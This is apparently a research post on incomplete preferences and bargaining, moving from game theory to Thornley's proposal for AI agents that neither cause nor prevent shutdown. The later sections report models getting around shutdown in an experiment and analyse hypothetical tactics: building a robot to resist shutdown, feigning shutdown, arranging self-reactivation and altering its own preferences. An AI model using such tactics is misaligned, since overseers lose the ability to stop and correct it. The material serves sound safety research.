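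If John were stronger, with a 0.7 probability of surviving a fight compared with 0.2 for David, he would reject a coin toss. Both would still gain from a lottery that gave John the seat with probability between 0.7 and 0.8. As long as fighting risks wasting the seat, some lottery is better for both.

Another commenter proposed dealing with irreversible outcomes by replacing "John is dead" with "John will die tomorrow" and letting people trade today. On the island, John and David could trade chances of getting tomorrow's seat, and they could reverse any such trade until the boat leaves. This gives them the time they need to make an agreement, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will keep it.

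#### Why the loser may not comply

Suppose they toss a coin and David loses. If he keeps his word, he will die. If he fights, he will survive with probability 0.4. Unless he cares about something besides his own survival, he will fight. Both can foresee this. They are still happy to agree to the toss, but each knows that his chance of survival is still only 0.4, the same as without an agreement.

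The island case differs from the pizza case, where John and David made incompatible demands and signed no contract, though some contracts would have benefited both. On the island, they agree readily, but the agreement has no effect. *Why Not Subagents?* makes an exception for parties who can't agree on a contract, but it assumes that parties who sign one will carry it out.

The pizza contract also has a loser, but it is much easier to enforce. Whichever of John and David gives way on the last offer loses one unit of utility. A fine worth slightly more than that for refusing a promised swap would make both keep to the contract. No fine would deter David on the island, because he will die if he complies. He also has no future dealings in which a good reputation would benefit him.

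Outside help could make the lottery work. For example, the boat's crew could hold the draw and take only the winner aboard. If the crew might fail to stop a fight, the result depends on how much the loser cares about keeping his word. Suppose David loses, and keeping his word is worth 0.05 to him on the scale where survival is worth 1. If the crew enforces the draw with probability e, fighting gives him a survival chance of 0.4(1 − e), so he will comply only if e is above 0.875.

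The winner may not comply either. David might accept a smaller chance of the seat in return for John's promise to support David's family. If John then wins, David will be dead and unable to hold him to the promise when it falls due. David should therefore give up part of his chance only if he trusts John or if someone else can enforce the promise.

The first commenter considered death one example of a wider problem, since people and societies make many irreversible choices between options that are hard to compare, and cited the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson on how to live one's life. In such choices, it matters whether the losing side of a lottery is another person. Suppose someone with a preferential gap between accounting and music tosses a coin to choose a career, and it comes up accounting. She may regret giving up music, but she doesn't prefer it to accounting, so she has no reason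 to break her agreement with herself. David does have a reason to break his agreement, because he prefers being rescued to watching John leave.

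## Bargains that fail because valuations are hidden or contracts cost too much

John and David could replace their contract with payments of $1.50 because each knew what every swap was worth to the other. People often know only what a trade is worth to themselves. For this reason, a commenter under *Why Not Subagents?* doubted that subagents can always contract to complete their preferences. The commenter cited the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that rational people with hidden valuations can't always make trades that would benefit them both. The commenter added that contracts might also be expensive to make.

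### Why an eager trader pretends to be reluctant

Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, uses the sale of a single object to illustrate the problem. The seller values it at either $0 or $80, and the buyer values it at either $20 or $100. Each value has probability one half, and each person knows only their own. Suppose a mediator asks both people for their values and recommends a sale at the midpoint whenever the buyer's is higher.

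If the buyer is honest, a seller who values the object at $0 expects $30 from telling the truth, because the price will be $10 or $50 with equal probability. If he claims to value it at $80, he can sell only to a buyer who values it at $100, but the price is then $90, so he expects $45 and does better by lying. A buyer who values the object at $100 has the same reason to claim $20. If both lie, they miss a sale that would have gained them $100 in total.

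The mediator can remove the incentive to lie by making anyone who claims to be reluctant risk losing the sale. In the best plan, when only one person claims to be reluctant, the sale goes ahead with probability 5/6, at a price that would give that person no profit if the claim were true. The eager seller expects $33.33 whether he lies or not, so he gains nothing by lying. But honest traders still miss a worthwhile sale one time in twelve.

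No other way of bargaining has a lower failure rate. Whatever procedure people use, a mediator could ask for their true values, work out how they would have bluffed, and recommend the outcome those bluffs would have produced. Economists call this the revelation principle. It lets Myerson cover every possible procedure by examining only those in which people have no reason to lie.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

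Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no way of bargaining produces a sale in exactly those cases where the buyer values the object more than the seller does, under these conditions:

- Each person knows only their own valuation and regards the other's as an independent draw from a range in which every value is possible.
- The two ranges overlap, so it is uncertain whether a sale is worthwhile.
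- Either person can refuse to take part after learning their own valuation.
- No outsider subsidises the sale.

They also assume that both people are risk-neutral and value every dollar equally.

The theorem applies to the sale of a veto. Suppose John and David have an anchovy pizza and someone offers to swap it for a pepperoni one. David would normally veto the swap, but John can pay him not to. Let c be David's loss from the swap in dollars and v be John's gain. Each knows only his own figure and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If they made the swap whenever v exceeded c, their combined gain would average 1/6 of a dollar, because v exceeds c half the time, by an average of 1/3.

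Suppose some procedure did produce a sale in exactly those cases. When John's gain is v, he would get the waiver with probability v, the chance that David's loss is below v. If his gain were slightly higher, he could still bargain as though it were v, getting the waiver just as often and benefiting slightly more each time. His expected profit must therefore rise with his gain at a rate of at least v, and it can't start below zero, because he can refuse to take part. This makes it at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all his possible gains. By the same reasoning, David's expected profit must also average at least 1/6. Together they need at least 1/3, but the swaps create only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply the rest.

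Without a subsidy, the best procedure produces a sale only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. John and David can achieve this by each writing down a price and trading at the midpoint if John's bid is at least David's asking price. Myerson and Satterthwaite report Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson's finding that, in equilibrium, David asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and John bids 2v/3 + 1/12. If David would lose 40 cents and John would gain 60, David asks for about 52 cents and John bids about 48, so they keep the anchovy.

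David asks for more than his loss, c, because the sales he risks losing are worth little to him. If he asked for exactly c, the sales closest to failing would be at prices barely above c. By asking slightly more, he loses only sales that would have gained him almost nothing, and he gets a better price on the rest. John bids low for the same reason.

The table compares several ways of selling the waiver. The figures for total gains follow from the rules for when a sale takes place.

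| Way of selling the waiver | When they make the swap | Probability | Average total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full efficiency (impossible here) | v is above c | 1/2 | 1/6, or about 0.167 |
| Each names a price | v exceeds c by at least 1/4 | 9/32 | 9/64, or about 0.141 |
| Fixed price of 50 cents | v is above 1/2 and c is below 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8, or 0.125 |
| Broker who maximises profit | v exceeds c by at least 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/12, or about 0.083 |

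With the best procedure, John and David miss 7/16 of the worthwhile swaps but lose only about 16% of the possible gain, because the swaps they miss are those that would have helped least.

John Wentworth and Lorell suggested that a third party could earn a share of the gains by arranging the missing contracts. If John and David can trade only through a broker, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the broker earns most by offering David v − 1/2 and charging John c + 1/2. The broker then makes 1/24 of a dollar on average, and John and David share another 1/24. This broker would therefore leave half of the possible gains unrealized.

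### Cases outside the theorem

The result requires every value in the ranges to be possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. At a fixed price of 2, they trade whenever a sale is worthwhile. But if the values in between have even a tiny probability, no procedure is fully efficient.

With only a few possible values, who holds the veto at the start can also matter. Myerson reverses the roles in his example, making the person who values the object at $20 or $100 the owner and the other person the potential buyer. A fixed price of $50 then always leaves the object with whoever values it more. Ronald Coase had argued that without transaction costs, free trade would lead to an efficient result regardless of who owned what at first. Myerson treats people's incentives to hide information as one source of those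 costs.

The textbook section *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* mentions later work by Preston McAfee and Philip Reny on exceptions to the theorem. Efficient trade may be possible if the two people's information is correlated or if they can trade any quantity of a good. The theorem also relies on the assumption that the value of a dollar is constant for each person. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* drops that assumption and constructs an efficient procedure by choosing the probability that each person gets the good. The pizza contract also uses probabilities in place of payments, so the theorem doesn't directly show that the contract must fail when tastes are hidden.

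### Signing before learning your own valuation

Hidden valuations would matter much less if John and David could sign a contract before either knew his own valuation. In *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, Crawford (1985) studies how the timing of a commitment affects what people with private information can achieve. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already found procedures that are fully efficient without a subsidy, but some people would reject these procedures once they knew their own preferences.

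In one such procedure for the veto waiver, John and David agree to report v and c when they learn them, and to make the swap if v is higher. Whether or not they swap, John pays David 1/4 + (v² − c²)/2 dollars, with a negative amount meaning that David pays John. If John reports r, he gets the swap with probability r, and his report adds r²/2 to his payment. Since vr − r²/2 is highest at r = v, he does best to report honestly. By similar reasoning, so does David.

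Before they learn their valuations, each expects to gain 1/12 of a dollar, and together they get the full 1/6. Afterwards, John would want to withdraw if his gain is below about 41 cents, and David would if his loss is above about 59 cents. Similarly, one of them would refuse to sign the pizza contract once they had seen the first pizza.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, the contract comes before the trades, but it must also come before people know what they want. John and David presumably knew how they felt about anchovies long before they met, so there may never have been a time when both would have signed it.

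### Contracts that disclose information on conditions

The commenter anticipated the reply that software might let people reveal private information only if others do the same. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) develops a theory of contracts that do this.

Being able to prove what you know doesn't always prevent bargaining from breaking down. In one example, a country offers to divide a territory with another, which may have a strong or a weak army. The second country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack. It may therefore keep them out even if its army is strong. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers less than a country with a strong army would accept, which leads to war if the army is strong.

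In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each party submits a device, such as a computer program, that reads the others' devices before deciding what to disclose and do. If all the devices match an agreed plan, they share their information and carry out the plan. If one party submits something else, the other devices disclose nothing to that party and punish it. In the example, the second country could reveal its strength only to a device bound not to exploit the weak point.

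Any result that the parties can achieve together, including any efficient one, is then an equilibrium, provided that each expects to do at least as well as under the punishment. For John and David, the programs could reveal v and c to each other and make the swap at the midpoint price whenever v exceeded c. Neither could gain by exaggerating, because the programs would disclose only true figures, so John and David would get the full 1/6.

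Two programs that each wait to see what the other does could run forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by having the programs simulate each other and, with a small probability, cooperate without checking. A shared random signal makes both programs skip the check at the same time. A cheat can exploit the unchecked cooperation only slightly. If the programs skip the check with a probability of 1%, cheating gains at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

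These contracts only work if the parties can verify each other's information and commitments, and DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no human institution or AI system of the time could do this well enough. Sharing a program's code may also reveal the information it is meant to protect, so they suggest putting copies of the programs in a sealed environment that deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak anything. Developers working separately might also build programs that can't interpret each other's commitments. Even if all this worked, the parties would still have to agree on one of the many efficient results. The commenter thought that in many cases such contracts would probably take too many resources to be worth making.

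### What the pizza contract can afford

Signing costs can prevent a contract even when no valuations are hidden. Under the veto rule, John's expected utility plus twice David's is 6.625, and no policy can raise this total above 7, so John's gain plus twice David's is at most 0.375. If signing costs each of them k units of utility, each must gain at least k to make up for it, so 3k can't exceed 0.375. If the cost is above 0.125 each, no contract benefits them both.

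Whether a contract is worth signing also depends on who pays for it. Suppose a notary charges 0.3 units. If John and David split the fee equally, each pays 0.15 and no contract is worth signing. If John pays all of it, they can agree on any probability between 0.675 and 0.75 that David's promise takes effect.

When contracts are costly, people may sign a cruder one instead of none. A contract to toss a coin for whose ranking to follow gains each of them only 0.0625, but it is easy to write. If it costs each of them 0.05, and the finely balanced contract costs 0.12, the coin toss leaves them better off. It also completes their preferences, since neither ranking has gaps. If they expect to share many pizzas, they can spread the cost of one contract over all of them. If a contract gains each person 0.125 an evening and costs each of them 1 unit, the gain exceeds the cost after more than eight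 evenings.

Another commenter pointed out that the parties might not want to complete their preferences if they care about the bargaining itself, such as how much coordination it takes or how they use randomness. Suppose David dislikes settling dinner by drawing lots, and doing so lowers his utility by 0.2. He will refuse the randomised contract, because the most he can gain from any version John accepts is 0.1875.

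They could get around this dislike by making the trades depend on the offers instead of the draw. John would always accept anchovy in exchange for mushroom, and David would accept pepperoni in exchange for anchovy only if the first offer was anchovy and the second was pepperoni. Each would gain 0.125, as under the randomised contract. But redrafting won't help if David dislikes giving up his veto, because keeping it is then part of what he wants. If he values it enough, the veto rule is no longer dominated.

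### When no available contract does better

Whether a missed gain shows that a policy is dominated depends on which alternatives we count. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compare six concepts of efficiency. These differ in when we judge people's welfare, such as before or after they learn their private information, and in whether we consider their incentives to lie. John and David's best procedure looks wasteful if we ignore those incentives, because they sometimes refuse a swap that would benefit John more than it would harm David. But once we include the incentives, no available procedure gives both of them a higher expected gain, so theirs is undominated even though it misses 7/16 of the worthwhile swaps.

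Holmstrom and Myerson also show that people may unanimously reject a rule that is efficient in this sense. Myerson's traders can illustrate how this might happen. One of his plans gives reluctant traders an expected profit of $5 and eager ones $25, while the plan that misses the fewest sales gives them $0 and $33.33. Two eager traders would both vote to switch from the first plan to the second, while a reluctant trader would vote against it. But a unanimous vote would reveal that both are eager. The seller could then claim to be reluctant and expect 5/6 of $80, or about $67, instead of the $50 he would get by being honest, so the switch would not give the traders what they expected.

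#### A gap that survives the best contract

When valuations are hidden, a pair can still behave as though they had a preferential gap even after signing the best contract available. Suppose that David and John have an anchovy pizza, and that under their contract they swap it for pepperoni only if John's gain exceeds David's loss by at least 25 cents. If David would lose 50 cents and John would gain 50 cents, they keep the anchovy. They still keep it if someone improves the pepperoni pizza so that John would gain 60 cents. Now suppose that they start with pepperoni instead, and David has to pay John to switch to anchovy. The same threshold applies with the roles reversed, so they keep the pepperoni. The pair keep whichever pizza they already have, even if the other is slightly improved.

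This resembles the original pizza eater, who would not trade in either direction. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, find the same pattern in a more general model. If hidden gains and losses are uniformly distributed and preferences meet certain standard conditions, the most efficient procedure is always biased towards the status quo.

We could describe John and David as maximising the sum of their utilities with a fee of 25 cents per swap, but this fee is a quarter of the largest possible gain, far more than the tiny fee that Wentworth and Lorell allow. We could also predict which pizza they would keep only if we knew which one they had first. The argument that an undominated group must be a utility maximiser relies on the group being able to sign any contract. John and David can't sign a contract that depends on the true values of v and c, because at least one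 of them would lie or refuse to take part.

### Two utility functions in one mind

Most of these obstacles disappear if the two utility functions belong to one person. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies only when a party knows a valuation that the other party doesn't, gains by misreporting it and can refuse to take part. A person choosing between accounting and music can consult both functions directly, and there is no second party to misreport a valuation or refuse the bargain. A single agent also doesn't face differing forecasts or a partner who might break a promise.

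The agent may not know its own preferences well. Suppose it thinks its weight on love can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, when the true range is 0.5 to 0.6. It believes it has a gap between accounting job A and musical career B. In fact, B scores at least as high as A across the true range, so the agent prefers B. If it commits to a weight of 0.42, it will always choose A, against a preference it didn't know it had. Without the commitment, it might make the same mistake once, but could correct it after learning more about itself. Limited self-knowledge is therefore a reason to delay a binding commitment, though it doesn't create the conflict of interest that causes bargains between people to fail.

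Working out a completion may also take effort. A commenter under *Why Not Subagents?* argued that any agent with finite precision has slightly incomplete preferences. A more precise version of the agent would do better by the agent's own standards, but the gain is usually small compared with the effort of representing and computing finer preferences. How much effort it takes depends on where the gaps come from. If they come from an imprecise exchange rate between love and money, choosing one weight fills them all. If the agent has to compare options pair by pair, 100 options require 4,950 comparisons.

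There is also no obvious principle for choosing the weight. Nash's bargaining rule starts from what each person would get without an agreement, but a utility function in someone's mind has no separate outcome to use as that starting point. We could use the result of the veto rule instead, but an agent that plans ahead would never accept that result when it is dominated. Unlike two people bargaining, however, a single agent can pick any weight that preserves its existing preferences, without a principle for choosing among them.

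Whether an agent precommits then depends on how the benefit compares with the cost. An agent that plans ahead and is certain to be offered the better-paid accounting job A+ gains nothing by completing its preferences, so it won't pay even a small amount to do so. An agent that can't control the odds of its own random choices can gain from precommitting. In the earlier example, a precommitment moved a probability of 0.2 from A to A+, which pays one more point of money, so the agent would pay up to 0.2 points for it.

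An agent that keeps its preferences incomplete may also need extra resources. To avoid dominated results, such an agent has to remember which options it has turned down, while an agent with a complete ranking only has to compare the options that remain. If remembering takes more resources than choosing and applying a weight, even an agent that plans well would rather complete its preferences.

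## An AI system meant to accept shutdown: whether its preference gaps would last

People may want to shut down an AI system that is behaving badly, and a capable system might try to stop them if it expected to achieve more by running longer. To prevent this, Thornley proposes training AI agents to have a preferential gap between shutting down earlier and shutting down later, so that they won't give up anything to bring about either. If such agents tend to complete their preferences, this protection could disappear after training.

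Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen AI models worked through maths problems and learned partway that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models got around the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that telling three leading models how to shut themselves down eliminated the behaviour. Thorstad thinks these results are weak evidence of what systems would do if a catastrophe were at stake.

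### Why indifference isn't enough

Suppose an agent earns money for its user and is indifferent between shutting down at noon with $5 and shutting down in the evening with $5. If it could earn $6 by evening, it would prefer to keep running and might pay to prevent an earlier shutdown. If it could earn $6 by noon, it might pay to bring the shutdown forward. Two theorems, one by Soares and colleagues and one by Thornley, generalise this example by showing that, under fairly mild conditions, agents with complete preferences will nearly always have a preference about when they shut down.

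A preferential gap can survive such changes. Thornley (2025) wants agents to satisfy a condition he calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. A POST-agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. It prefers making $6 before shutdown at noon to making $5 before shutdown at noon, but has no preference between either of these and making a million dollars before shutdown in the evening. A large enough raise would create a preference between accounting and music, but no improvement would give a POST-agent a preference between trajectories of different lengths.

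Benavoli and colleagues also argue that safe systems need incomplete preferences, using two games. In one, an AI system helps a person maximise utility functions that only the person knows. In the other, it must shut down when someone presses a button, neither cause nor prevent the press, and otherwise do its task well. They conclude that both games require agents that can reason under uncertainty and handle incomplete, non-Archimedean preferences. Under non-Archimedean preferences, one consideration can outweigh any amount of another, which violates the continuity axiom.

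Non-Archimedean preferences alone would not be enough to meet the requirement that an agent not interfere with its shutdown button. Suppose an agent ranks obeying the button above any sum of money, and otherwise prefers more money to less. It would shut down after a press, but it might prevent the press to earn more, since preventing a press doesn't count as disobeying the button. This agent's preferences are complete, so the example supports the case for preference gaps, but it doesn't show that an agent would keep them.

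### From POST to Neutrality+

Thornley argues that a competent agent never chooses between guaranteed lengths of time before shutdown. Whatever it does, it gives every length some probability, so it chooses between lotteries over the same lengths. This is a reply to the objection that an agent that chooses at random whenever it lacks a preference might resist shutdown half the time.

He first extends POST from trajectories to lotteries, using conditions that include Lederman's Negative Dominance. He then adds the condition that an agent that lacks a preference between several lotteries prefers not to pay to shift probability between them. For example, if an ice cream shop spins a wheel to choose your free flavour, and you have no preference between any of the flavours, you wouldn't bribe the server to make one likelier.

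These conditions imply Neutrality. Under Neutrality, the agent always chooses one lottery over another that covers the same lengths if the first is at least as good given each length and better given some length. In Thornley's example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or give up one paperclip to resist it.

| Choice | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
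|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised the expected number of paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares its choices separately for early and late shutdown, finds that resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip in both cases, and allows shutdown.

Neutrality doesn't settle choices where each option is better at a different length. Suppose one action earns $1 immediately and nothing later, while an investment earns nothing immediately and $3 later. The first is better if shutdown comes early, and the second if it comes late. To decide such cases, Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms within each length. Training also gives the agent an exchange rate between lengths, for example by making it indifferent between an extra dollar if shutdown comes early and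 an extra dollar if it comes late.

At that rate, the investment's earnings of 0 and 3 are as good as 1.5 and 1.5, which beat the other action's 1 and 1 at both lengths. Thornley derives Neutrality+ by repeating this kind of exchange and assuming transitivity and a weak form of independence. Under Neutrality+, the agent adds up each option's expected utility given each possible length, ignoring how likely each length is, and chooses the option with the highest total. It behaves like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it shuts down.

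Neutrality+ ranks all lotteries that cover the same trajectory lengths, and a competent agent faces only options of this kind. Thornley accepts that his agents' preferences are therefore complete in deployment, which bears on the dispute over precommitment. Training creates preference gaps between trajectories of different lengths, and those gaps shape a complete ranking that gives no weight to the chance of shutdown.

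### Two subagents and one button

In the comments under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth models the shutdown proposal with two subagents. One always prefers the button pressed, has preferences among outcomes in which it is pressed, and is indifferent among the rest. The other always prefers the button unpressed, and has preferences only among outcomes in which it is unpressed. He worries that the subagents will trade, so that the system sometimes causes the button to be pressed and sometimes prevents it.

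Wentworth gives no numbers, so here is an illustration. An agent is equally likely to get a quick job or a slow job. The quick job leaves its user with $10 if the agent shuts down at noon but $2 if it runs until evening, because it keeps using rented equipment. The slow job leaves the user with $2 if the agent shuts down at noon and $10 if it runs until evening. If the agent doesn't interfere, its operators press the shutdown button at noon half the time, whichever job it has. The noon subagent's utility is the number of dollars the user is left with if the operators press the button, and zero if they don't. The evening subagent's utility is that number if they don't press it, and zero if they do.

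| Policy | Noon subagent's expected utility | Evening subagent's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 3 | 3 |
| Always cause a press | 6 | 0 |
| Always prevent a press | 0 | 6 |
| Cause a press on the quick job, prevent it on the slow job | 5 | 5 |

Both subagents gain from the policy in the last row, which has the same structure as the pizza contract. Whether shutdown comes at noon or in the evening, the user now always has $10, whereas before they had only $2 half the time. Operators still see the button pressed half the time, but the agent now decides when, so an operator who needs to stop it during a slow job can no longer do so.

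Petersen points out that two subagents can't fully represent the preferences. A complete model would include a subagent for every way of filling the gaps, and even three trajectories could require five subagents. Adding these subagents wouldn't prevent the trade in this example. The trade only moves probability from $2 to $10 within each length, so every subagent that prefers more money at a given length gains.

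### Whether the agent itself wants the trade

Petersen's main reply is that a single agent with incomplete preferences isn't a group of negotiators, so he asked for a precommitment that the agent itself would strictly prefer over following Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM). Wentworth expects that whenever subagents would trade, a single agent with the same preferences would precommit to act as though the trade had happened, but he says he hasn't worked through the mathematics.

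In the example with two jobs, the agent prefers the trade to leaving the button alone. But it doesn't need a precommitment, because leaving the button alone is a dominated plan, which DSM already rules out. The agent can cause, prevent or ignore the press on each job, which gives nine plans. Five are undominated, and all five interfere with the button on at least one job. Petersen is right that a contract adds nothing to DSM here, but DSM alone doesn't keep the agent away from the button. He acknowledges that Thornley's proposal needs further conditions to do that.

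A third commenter raises a similar concern. Suppose an agent can get from its current unpressed state to a better unpressed state only by passing through a pressed one. For example, it might become inactive to avoid detection, having arranged to reactivate itself later. If it refuses because it can't compare pressed and unpressed states, it misses a guaranteed gain, but if it accepts, it behaves like a group of cooperating subagents.

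This case has the same structure as the career example, with the pressed state in place of the musician's career. Petersen replies that DSM lets the agent stop in the intermediate state or continue to the better one, so the agent has no reason to shift probability from one to the other. The commenter answers that DSM still forbids the agent to stay in its starting state. Both are right, but an agent that must leave its starting state has to influence the button.

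Whether POST blocks this route depends on what the agent values within each trajectory length. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, and his examples count only what the agent achieves before then. Since the trajectory ends at the signal, nothing the agent does after reactivating can improve it. But if the agent also cares about paperclips that exist after it shuts down, arranging its own restart could improve every trajectory, whatever its length, and under Neutrality the agent would favour doing so if it took few enough resources. If the agent only pretends to shut down and never receives the signal, POST doesn't apply, because the length hasn't changed.

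### Wentworth's test of behaviour

Wentworth proposes judging an agent by its revealed preferences. By that standard, a successful agent would never spend resources to cause or prevent a press of the shutdown button, but it would still spend them to get better outcomes after a press and without one. He argues that this combination must reveal a preferential gap.

For example, suppose an agent won't pay even a cent to switch from an unpressed outcome with $5 to a pressed outcome with $2, or to switch back. Suppose the same is true of that unpressed outcome and a pressed outcome with $10. If the agent's preferences were complete and it valued money steadily, each pressed outcome would be worth within a cent of the unpressed one, so the two pressed outcomes would differ by at most two cents. But the agent would pay a dollar to move from the pressed outcome with $2 to the one with $10.

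Petersen isn't certain whether capable agents following DSM would still show such a preference gap, because he hasn't yet analysed DSM together with all of Thornley's conditions. He is optimistic because, under his limits on trammelling, an agent may still choose any of the best options of each length.

Neutrality+ complicates the test because the outcomes in the example are certain, while a deployed agent chooses between lotteries that include both a press and no press. Suppose the agent can choose between a 90% and a 10% chance of a press, and in either case will earn $10 if the button is pressed and $5 if it isn't. The agent is indifferent between the two lotteries, and adding one cent to either would make the agent choose it. An observer would therefore see complete preferences over the available lotteries, even though the agent still refuses to pay to influence whether the button is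 pressed.

The agent passes if the test is whether it gives anything up to influence the button in a choice like this, but fails if the test requires a preference gap among the options it actually faces. The first test matters more for safety. Wentworth and Lorell's argument against strong incompleteness doesn't directly apply to the agent in deployment, because its choices there contain no strongly incomplete triple. The pressure on such an agent comes from another axiom.

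### A commitment made before the news

In Wentworth's model, each subagent wants its preferred state of the button to be more likely. Under Neutrality, a change in that probability has no value by itself, which removes one reason for the subagents to trade. But a trade can also affect what the agent earns given each length. The next table applies Neutrality to the two jobs. Suppose it costs $1 either to make a press less likely on the slow job, or to buy a device in advance that causes a press on the quick job and prevents one on the slow job.

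| When the agent chooses | Choice | Average dollars given noon shutdown | Average dollars given evening shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning that the job is slow | Leave the button alone | 2 | 10 |
| After learning that the job is slow | Pay $1 to make a press less likely | 1 | 9 |
| Before learning which job it has | Leave the button alone | 6 | 6 |
| Before learning which job it has | Pay $1 for the device | 9 | 9 |

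Once the agent knows the job, it leaves the button alone, because interfering costs a dollar at both lengths. Before it knows, it buys the device and would pay up to $4 for it. Neutrality+ therefore doesn't eliminate the gain from the trade, but it makes the agent unwilling to carry out the trade after learning the job. John and David had the same problem once they had seen their first pizza. The trade works only if something binds the agent beforehand.

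Thornley calls this possibility "managing the news", a term he takes from Soares and colleagues. In his example, the agent faces a coin toss. If the toss goes badly, the agent earns nothing more and shuts down late. If it goes well, the agent will probably shut down early, but it earns another $3 if it doesn't. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the toss goes well, which raises the total probability of earning the extra $3 from 0.1 to 0.4.

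If the agent is shut down early, it has $2 whether or not it builds the robot. If it is shut down late, it has $2.50 on average without the robot and about $3.33 with it, because building the robot means more of the late shutdowns follow a good toss. If the robot is free, Neutrality requires the agent to build it. If the robot costs $1, the averages with it fall to $1 for early shutdown and about $2.33 for late shutdown, so the agent declines. If the agent gives equal weight to a dollar under early shutdown and a dollar under late shutdown, it would build the robot for any price below about 42 cents.

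Thornley gives several reasons to expect little trouble in practice. To bind itself, the agent must use resources that it could spend on its goals, and people can increase the amount it needs. A neutral agent will also use the method that takes the fewest resources, even if people will notice. In another version of the example, it can build the robot secretly with a 1% chance of immediate shutdown, or openly with a 99% chance and save 50 cents. It ignores those probabilities, so it builds the robot openly to save the money.

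If the easiest method happens to be secret, he expects the agent mostly to commit itself to shutting down at once unless it gets the very best news. Any later shutdown would then almost always follow excellent news, so the agent would gain little more by also committing to resist shutdown.

These replies depend on how much a commitment costs and whether people can detect it. The $1 that deters the agent in Thornley's example wouldn't deter the agent with two jobs, which would pay up to $4 for its device. To make a commitment too expensive, developers would have to know roughly how much an agent could gain from it. They would also have to watch for commitments that don't look like resistance to shutdown, such as signing a contract with an outside service.

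Conditioning on length can also lead an agent to resist shutdown without any commitment. Thornley describes an agent that resists because surviving after resisting would show that it is powerful and can make more paperclips. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip if shutdown comes early and 3 if it comes late, while resisting gives it 0 if early and 10 if late. Neutrality alone permits resistance here, and Neutrality+ with equal exchange rates requires it. Thornley expects such an agent to spend very few resources on resisting, since surviving after hardly trying would be even better evidence of power. In his example, resisting raises its chance of late shutdown by only 0.0001.

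### Whether it would change its own preferences

Thornley considers two reasons an agent might change its preferences. The familiar one is that it could fill its preference gaps to avoid money pumps. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid them through resolute choice instead. Some philosophers call resolute choice irrational because it lets past events affect present preferences. Thornley replies that a designer only needs to know whether an agent can choose this way, and that it clearly can.

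The other reason is that neutral agents violate independence. The agent with two jobs prefers to leave the button alone once it knows the job is slow, but beforehand it prefers a plan that prevents the button from being pressed if the job is slow. Thornley acknowledges that money pumps exist for agents that violate independence, and that this could lead a neutral agent to modify itself. If it changed its preferences so that it would later choose to resist shutdown, it would no longer be safe to shut down. He replies, as he does for the robot, that changing its own preferences is likely to be difficult and resource-intensive, that the least demanding way would probably be easy to notice, and that the most attractive change would mostly make the agent shut down early.

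His two answers are in tension, although the paper doesn't discuss this. A fully resolute agent can manage the news without a robot or new preferences. Before learning which job it has, it can plan to prevent a press on the slow job, then follow the plan even though it would later prefer not to. To avoid this, the agent must use its plan only as a tiebreaker and abandon it when it later has a strict preference against it. That limited resoluteness is enough to avoid money pumps based on gaps. If interfering has any drawback, Neutrality gives the agent a strict preference against it. If interfering has no drawback, the agent is indifferent, and using the plan as a tiebreaker could still lead it to prevent the press.

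An agent may also create other agents whose preferences differ from its own. Thornley observes that exact copies would share its neutrality, and that making a capable copy without that neutrality would probably require a new training process. The original agent would then face its own alignment problem, since the new agent might not do what it wants. These difficulties make harmful successors less likely, but they could lessen as AI systems get better at training others.

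### Training agents to choose at random

Researchers have begun to test whether training can produce the preferences this proposal needs. Their reward function, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), implements Thornley's idea of reducing the reward when the agent repeats choices it can't remember.

In a simplified example, an agent plays twice, choosing a short or a long trajectory each time. It earns 1 for the first play and 1 for the second, but the second earns only 0.5 if the agent repeats the same length. Always choosing the same length earns 1.5. Alternating would earn 2, but the agent can't remember its first choice. If it chooses the short trajectory with probability p each time, it expects 2 − 0.5(p² + (1 − p)²). This is highest, at 1.75, when p is one half, so training rewards the agent for choosing at random with equal probability.

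Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, used DReST to train simple agents to navigate gridworlds, small artificial environments made of squares. By their measures, the agents learned to be both useful (pursuing their goals effectively given each length) and neutral (choosing randomly between lengths).

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to larger neural networks and to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested whether the training generalised to situations the agents hadn't seen. In a post of the same name, they report that agents trained with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms were 11% and 18% more useful than agents trained with a more conventional reward. The language models came close to the maximum score for usefulness.

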